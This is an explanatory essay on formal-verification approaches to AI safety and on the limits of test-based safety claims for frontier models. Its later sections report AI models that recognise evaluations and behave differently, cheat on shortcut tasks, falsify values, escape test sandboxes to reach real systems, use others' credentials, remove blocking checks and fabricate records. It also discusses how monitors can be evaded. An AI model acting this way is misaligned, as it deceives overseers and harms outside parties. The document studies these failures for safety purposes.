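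Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The paper concedes that writing them by hand may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, so machines would have to help. Language models might write the world model as a program that people can read, or a learning program could use Bayesian inference to assign probabilities to many theories. Exact inference is usually too slow, but approximations get better with more computation.

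The paper suggests modelling human behaviour without probabilities. The model lists what a person might do, and the verifier checks the specification for each possibility. For instance, a visitor may or may not step in front of the robot, and the robot has to be safe in both cases.

The paper uses a simple formula to account for errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. The same expression appeared earlier for changed transition probabilities, and here too ε has to come from outside the model. This version also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run. Their probabilities would then add up, so the guaranteed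 probability of safety is only 1−nε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that probability is zero instead of 37%.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has long maintained a popular software-testing tool, rejects the larger claims for this approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Its advocates haven't solved the problem, he says: "you've just moved it around a bit". They now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. (He also objects that neural networks are far too large for formal proofs, but the proposal can treat the network as a black box.)

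Another critic, Andrew Dickson, makes a similar argument with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to rule out certain faults in the onboard software. They had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely, because that also depended on the hardware and on conditions on Mars.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if AI systems become dangerous because they can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

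This last argument is weak. A verifier can't use knowledge in a neural network until someone can extract and check it, and a system can do harm without predicting anything, as the robot does on wet floors. The comparison with other strategies is fairer and gives a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that any particular list of them is complete.

The two sides may be closer than they sound. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, now directs a programme based on similar ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds could agree with this, and with her view that people need to audit both carefully.

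### What over-approximation can cover

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. Where people can't assign a probability (Knightian uncertainty), she proposes imprecise probabilities, which express ignorance through a set of distributions instead of a single one. ARIA therefore wants its programme's modelling framework to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

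The robot's intervals already work like this. They allow each slip rate to be anywhere from 0.0154 to 0.0264, and the verifier assumes the worst case. That answers the objection that nobody knows the exact slip rates, but not the objection that the model omits wetness, because no pair of rates fits the mopped floors, however wide the intervals are.

The engineers could have built a larger set, however. Suppose they keep the interval for the first corridor but let the slip rate after a first slip be anything from 0 to 1. The certified bound is then 0.0264 × 1 = 0.0264, which is safely above the true failure probability of 0.0040. They don't need to know about the mopping for this, as long as they doubt that the corridors are unrelated. Other sets give other bounds:

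| What the set leaves open | What the engineers still assume about slipping | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates, within their intervals | Unrelated slips, and floors like those in the tests | 0.0007 |
| First rate within its interval, rate after a slip up to 0.2 | No floor with a slip rate above 0.2, and floors like those in the tests | 0.0053 |
| First rate within its interval, rate after a slip up to 1 | Floors like those in the tests | 0.0264 |
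| Both rates up to 0.2 | No floor with a slip rate above 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Both rates up to 1 | Nothing | 1 |

Only the first bound is false on the mopped floors, and the last is true everywhere but useless. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build over-approximations of complex systems that are both sound and informative. Even with two corridors, the bound becomes much weaker each time the engineers drop an assumption. None of these sets covers a robot that tips over without slipping, because the model has no such transition.

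Biology is a much harder case. Hatfield-Dodds criticises the idea of requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann thinks that showing a virus can't infect people wouldn't require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it into a human cell, and to refuse the sequence if one might. Over-approximating usually rules out some acceptable cases, and here it would block some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only one route to harm. A virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy a wheat harvest, and the model would include that risk only if someone had thought of it.

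### Monitors and the word "guarantee"

Ammann also points out that a monitor can catch a mismatch between the model and the world and hand control to a more cautious system. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that monitoring is a good idea, but says it would serve no purpose if people really believed they had a guarantee.

They seem to mean different things by "guarantee". Ammann's guarantee applies only if the model is sound, and a monitor helps check whether it is, so the two are compatible. In everyday speech, a guarantee has no such condition. Many people who hear "guaranteed safe AI" will probably take it in the everyday sense, much as readers of a bare "99%" supply their own meaning, and will expect more than the definition covers.

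Even a good monitor may raise the alarm too late, as with the flask of toxic gas. The detector that counts double slips can't raise the alarm before the fourth failure, because each double slip adds only 2.2 to its score and the threshold is 6.9. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, where even one failure may be too many, and an AI system trying to evade the monitor may show no warning signs beforehand.

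### A learner that weighs many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a list of theories about the world to avoid relying on one model. Their learner gives each theory a prior probability and updates that probability as data come in. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail computes a bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

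They explain the idea with a committee whose members' theories all fit the data. One unknown member is right. If the committee averages its predictions, it may outvote the one person who correctly foresees harm. Always believing the gloomiest member would be safe, but in practice some members' theories are much less plausible than others. The learner therefore picks the "cautious" theory τ that maximizes

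P(τ | data) × P(harm | τ, data)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound. The proof assumes a countable list of distinct theories, with the true theory on it and a prior probability above zero.

Suppose the robot's learner has only two theories, unrelated slips with a prior of 0.999 and mopped floors with a prior of 0.001, and the floors really are mopped. The calculation runs as follows:

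1. Before any data, the two products are 0.999 × 0.00044 and 0.001 × 0.0040. The first is about 109 times larger, so the learner reports a failure probability of 0.00044, which is nine times too low.
2. Each crossing adds about 0.006, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of mopped floors. This is the relative entropy between the two theories, which measures how quickly data tell them apart.
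3. After roughly 790 crossings, the products are equal. From about then on, the learner reports 0.0040, the true figure.
4. Mopped floors become the more probable theory only after about 1,160 crossings, so the cautious rule issues its warning some 370 crossings earlier than a learner that trusts the likeliest theory.

About 3,100 crossings would be enough if the prior for mopped floors were one in a billion, but no number would be enough if it were zero.

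If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. Among models that treat slips as independent, the closest match to the mopped floors has a slip rate of 0.0209 in both corridors. The learner would become increasingly certain that the failure probability is 0.00044. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true theory having some prior weight.

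This is still a weaker premise than the robot's engineers needed. The theories don't require Markov states, and a single list can include wet floors, worn wheels and links between the corridors. But a slip rate can be any number between 0 and 1, so a countable list will probably omit the true one. This matters little for the robot if the list includes a rate close to the true one, and statisticians have results for continuous families of theories, though these require their own conditions. The theorem proves that the bound eventually becomes valid, but the engineers can't tell from it when they have enough data, because the number of observations needed depends on the unknown truth and on luck.

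Independence matters because, when every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution, two different theories disagree slightly about each one, so the evidence keeps growing. With dependent data, two theories might disagree about the first few crossings and agree about all the rest, in which case no amount of further data will separate them. Bengio and colleagues give an example where the true theory never comes to dominate. Their separate bounds for dependent data also rely on comparing the true theory with its rivals, and they hold only with a stated probability.

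The paper suggests that engineers could get independent data by running a policy several times and drawing transitions at random from the runs. An auditor should ask how many runs there were. Shuffling the 100,000 crossings of the hundred robots would hide which robot made each crossing, but the log would still contain data from only about ten sets of worn wheels.

Someone also has to fix the list and the priors in advance. If a language model reads the log and then proposes theories that fit it, the engineers are using the same data to choose a model and to judge it, and they need the corrections described earlier.

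Finally, the guardrail needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce that data to future work. They do consider an agent that tampers with the record to hide harm. Harm can also be hidden by accident, as it was from the engineers whose robot uploaded its log only on arrival.

### Which uses the advocates have in mind

Advocates don't expect the approach to suit every AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is hard to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. Ammann also considers chatbots a poor fit. She prefers fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, and her programme's examples include balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

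The first focus of ARIA's programme is cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for proposals, argues that "pure cyber" is bounded because an attacker can only send bits through wires. Engineers can therefore, in principle, specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else.

Most of the premises are easier to establish for a program running on a processor. People designed both, so they can look up the states instead of guessing them, and the argument doesn't depend on samples. But processor manuals describe behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and the argument excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and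 that trusted parts may rest on assumptions that fail in use. Its funding call therefore includes money for a separate team to attack whatever the others have verified.

### ARIA's programme in late 2026

ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". One part of the programme would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, wrote that he had cancelled that part because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway.

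The thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has two parts:

- **Tooling** covers the theory of modelling languages, software for storing and checking very large proofs, ways for people to steer and audit the work of AI agents, and the question of who decides which risks are acceptable.
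- **Applications** tries the methods on real systems, starting with a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects.

Under the call, three to six teams would work in eight-week cycles. They would spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers would have a week to try to break it, and everyone would spend the last week reviewing the results. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the next deadline for proposals. The whole programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Some of the theory projects have closed, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists others as active, including one on certifying AI agents in the world. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote several of the papers on interval models discussed earlier, leads that project.

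The cybersecurity projects are a poor test of guarantees on learned world models, because they verify software against specifications that people write. Even complete success would be little evidence that engineers can find the right states for a power grid from data. The pendulum described earlier took billions of simulated transitions to certify, which gives some idea of how far current methods are from certifying a learned model of a power grid.

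The thesis names climate, epidemics and the economy as a further frontier, and suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a much weaker claim. For example, the robot's five-state model is consistent but wrong by a factor of nine on mopped floors.

In January, Milmo (2026) reported Dalrymple's warning about AI risks in the Guardian article *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*. In remarks that Mint relayed, Dalrymple said nobody can assume that advanced AI systems are reliable, because the science needed for this is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He sees controlling and mitigating the downsides as the next best thing. He was talking about AI systems in general, and a gatekeeper makes sense precisely when the AI behind it may be unreliable. But the gatekeeper depends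 on a world model, and showing that the model is sound also takes time.

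## Applying the checks to test-based claims about frontier models

Developers already release frontier models, the most capable current AI models, without a verified world model. Much of the evidence that these systems are safe comes from tests. A developer gives the AI a set of tasks and reports the fraction of runs in which it does something unacceptable.

### A failure rate as a world model

Anyone who expects the measured rate to hold in use is relying on a very simple world model. It has one starting state ("a run begins"), two outcomes ("acceptable" and "failed") and a single unknown probability p. It merges all tasks, users and tools into that one starting state.

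Suppose an AI gets through 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

For any large number n of clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

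A bound of 0.001 is weak for a product with many users. If people start a million runs a day, it allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. Run length also matters. OpenAI wrote in July 2026, after pausing internal use of an AI built for long tasks, that a test should reflect the distribution and length of real runs. If the test runs last an hour and the risk is the same in every hour, the bound of 0.001 grows to about 0.095 for a 100-hour job.

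The earlier checks also apply. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, the independent unit may be the task, just as it was the robot in the worn-wheels example, and 100 clean tasks support a bound of only 0.03. If the developer has tuned the AI on the same tasks, the clean record partly results from data reuse. The bound also depends on the stopping rule. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a tool that ends a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough, so a bound computed from such a test has to account for the repeated looks at the data.

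Unlike the robot, an AI may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, and it may act on things outside the test.

### When the AI recognises the test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It was already a problem for safety reviews in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

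*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, shows how the behaviour can arise during training. It examines a stretch of training for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. o3 was given alignment tests, which check whether an AI acts as its developers intend. The share of runs in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

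These figures cover only what the AI writes down. In one alignment test, o3 had to record values that exceeded a limit and had an incentive to falsify them. Between the late stage of this training and the released version, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the released AI acted well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. A forum review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, mentions a more recent case where Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test but left no trace of this in its written reasoning.

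Models are also recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, says that more capable AI models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. An environment that looked realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

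To see what this does to the bound, suppose that the runs the AI recognised carry no information about how it behaves in use. If it recognised a share r of the n runs, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n(1−r)). Because no run failed, the testers need to know only how many runs the AI recognised, not which ones. For the 3,000 clean runs, this gives:

| Share of runs recognised | Runs that still count | 95% upper bound |
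|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| 20% | 2,400 | 0.00125 |
| 57% | 1,290 | 0.0023 |
| 90% | 300 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 30 | 0.095 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Losing a fifth of the runs, about the share that o3 reached, does little damage. Even at 57% the bound is only a little more than twice as high. But the calculation assumes that the AI is equally likely to recognise every kind of run, and o3's remarks appeared in alignment tests and not in tests of ability. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 tasks offer an opportunity to do harm, such as falsifying a log, and the AI recognises exactly those. The recognised share is then 10% and the formula gives 0.0011, but the testers have learned nothing about what the AI does with a real opportunity. If one run in 100 offers such an opportunity in use, the failure probability can be as high as

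0.99 × 0.0011 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

ten times what the formula gives. A developer who reports a single recognition rate for a whole set of tests therefore leaves out the number that matters most, which is the rate on the tasks where the AI could do harm.

### Which way recognition pushes the result

Discarding the recognised runs is a cautious choice for someone who doesn't know how recognition changes behaviour. The obvious guess is that an AI behaves better when it knows that someone is watching, and there is some evidence for this. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment from the documentation of Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features of the AI associated with, for example, fake or suspicious content. It then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. (Suppressing a feature can have other effects too, so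 this doesn't isolate recognition completely.)

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler on two of Anthropic's models. The test was a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line to say that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had worked out for itself that it was in such a benchmark, the test could have understated its cheating by a factor of five. The author calls the result very tentative, since it is the work of a couple of days and uses one environment.

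OpenAI found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six AI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test checked whether an agent respects warnings, the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The article also reports that the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

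The explanation seems to be what the AI thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for an attack. In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the AI about the test. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised the success rate and naming a wrong one lowered it. That may explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, because the line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured.

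The AI's belief about its situation is a hidden state, like the wetness of the floor. The measured rate is an average over the guesses the AI made about its situation during the tests, and the mix of guesses will probably be different in use. For the six OpenAI models, the test was too pessimistic, which is the safe direction for a certificate to err. But all six came from one developer and took one test, and the test cases were only approximately matched to real cases, so we can't assume that a test of the next AI will err in the same direction.

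One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes personal details, and has the new AI continue them. This also improves coverage and makes the test cases more like ordinary use. For agents, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate tool responses. The company admits that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal the simulation, so the method only reduces the problem. The conversations also come from users of an older AI, who may ask a more capable one for different things.

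### When the test environment is not what its designers think

A tester who gives an AI dangerous tasks usually assumes that it can't affect anything outside the test. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed cases where agents had acted on real targets during tests, as The Indian Express reported in August:

- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its AI models had reached the internet from environments run by third parties and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It blamed misconfigured environments.
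- OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. According to the company, they obtained answers to the test from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.
- AISI found that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. The British minister for AI said that the attempts failed and that AISI quickly stopped them.

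A similar mistake followed during training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a configuration error in OpenAI's network gave an AI limited internet access on 20 September, although the company believed the AI had none. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

In terms of the robot's certificate, the designers had left a possible transition out of the model. The robot's engineers could allow for an omitted outcome by computing how often it might occur without appearing in the log. That calculation is less reassuring here, because three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, and at that rate a batch of 3,000 runs would contain none about 94% of the time. The average rate may also mislead, because the cases depended on faults in particular environments. If only 1,000 of the runs took place in those environments, the rate there was three in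 1,000.

The mistake can also make the failure count wrong. A program that checks only what happens inside the test environment may record a run as clean when the agent caused damage outside it. If one of the 3,000 clean runs was actually a failure, the 95% bound rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0016, and if three were, to 0.0026. In a test of ability, an agent that obtains the answers can score highly without using the ability being tested.

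Some of these tests deliberately differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had given its agents broader capabilities than they normally have, and AISI tested versions that were not available to the public. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a released product would do the same thing, but much better evidence about the assumption of isolation, which the testers needed to run the tests safely.

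OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. Testing the isolation this way is better than assuming it works, but a failed attempt shows only that those models found no way out.

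Cutting a test environment off from the outside world makes it safer, but probably gives the AI more clues that it is in a test. Developers then have to imitate the missing connections convincingly, while AI is getting better at noticing imitations. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that Anthropic tries to make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure.

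### Conditions that developers state themselves

Developers have become fairly open about these weaknesses. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. In the passage quoted by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage, not use of the AI inside or outside the company, so they can't by themselves support a claim about deployment.

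OpenAI also recommends that developers track whether an AI recognises tests and block further progress if recognition passes a set threshold. The earlier formula suggests how to choose the threshold. The bound from 3,000 clean runs stays below 0.002 only if the AI recognises fewer than half of them as tests. But a threshold gives developers a reason to push the measured rate down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training an AI against reasoning about being tested may only teach it to hide that reasoning.

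In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports on transcripts from an automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the AI's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice the AI made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results, in which 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

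This is more useful than counting remarks, because it includes recognition that the AI doesn't mention. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the AI behave better or worse, or by how much. Someone who needs a bound can discard 43% of the runs, which raises the bound from 0.0010 to only about 0.0018, but this again assumes recognition is spread evenly over harmless and dangerous tasks. Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this could weaken the evidence from their behaviour.

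Public bodies are also addressing these gaps. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes to its own tests and the work that remains. Later that month, it issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

A House of Commons committee report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten weaknesses, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and insufficient controls on training, testing and containment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026). Companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants a regulator with the legal power to require independent verification.

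An outsider who has only a published failure rate can't check most of the premises behind it. Real conversations are the best evidence of whether the tests resemble actual use, but OpenAI says outside evaluators generally can't see them because they are private. In November, the company agreed to let four organisations work with some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that Transluce, for example, will look for what OpenAI's alignment tests miss, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors may receive source code, test data and unreleased versions of the models. This access is much closer to what an auditor of the robot would ask for, although OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

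### Several imperfect kinds of evidence

Developers don't claim that a clean test record proves an AI safe. OpenAI's argument is that different kinds of evidence, each with its own limitations, together support a stronger conclusion than any of them alone. It describes three:

| Kind of evidence | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparisons between AI models, and warnings when a known fault returns | The AI may recognise them, and they cover only faults that someone has thought of |
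| Observation during training and use | Behaviour in a wide range of real tasks | Monitors miss some failures, and rare ones take a long time to appear |
| Auditor agents that search for misbehaviour | Failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for | A search doesn't sample ordinary use, so it gives no failure rate |

The argument has some merit. OpenAI's auditor agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. Counting clean runs on fixed tests would not have revealed this. The fixed tests were still useful, because models that scored better on the test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use. That helps a developer choose between two versions, but a certificate requires the failure rate itself, which the same test got wrong by 10 to 37 points. Anthropic likewise says it will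 keep parallel lines of argument rather than rely on more realistic tests alone.

As with the two-legged arguments for nuclear software, the gain depends on whether the kinds of evidence can fail for the same reason. Fixed tests, simulated deployments and auditor agents all put the AI in an artificial situation, so an AI that recognises one may well recognise the others. Observation of real use is the least exposed to this. It also produces far more data. If developers watch three million real runs with a monitor that catches half of all failures, and it never raises an alarm, the 95% bound is about

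3 / (0.5 × 3,000,000) = 0.000002.

Even a mediocre monitor can thus support a much stronger claim than 3,000 tests can. However, the 0.5 has to be established separately from the log, which gives no bound on kinds of failure that the monitor never catches. This evidence is also available only once the AI is in use, when a failure does real harm.

A test-based claim may not last long either. OpenAI says that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may no longer be enough for the next. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models. A developer that had watched an older model for three million runs would have had no direct evidence about Astra's failure rate on the day Astra replaced that model.
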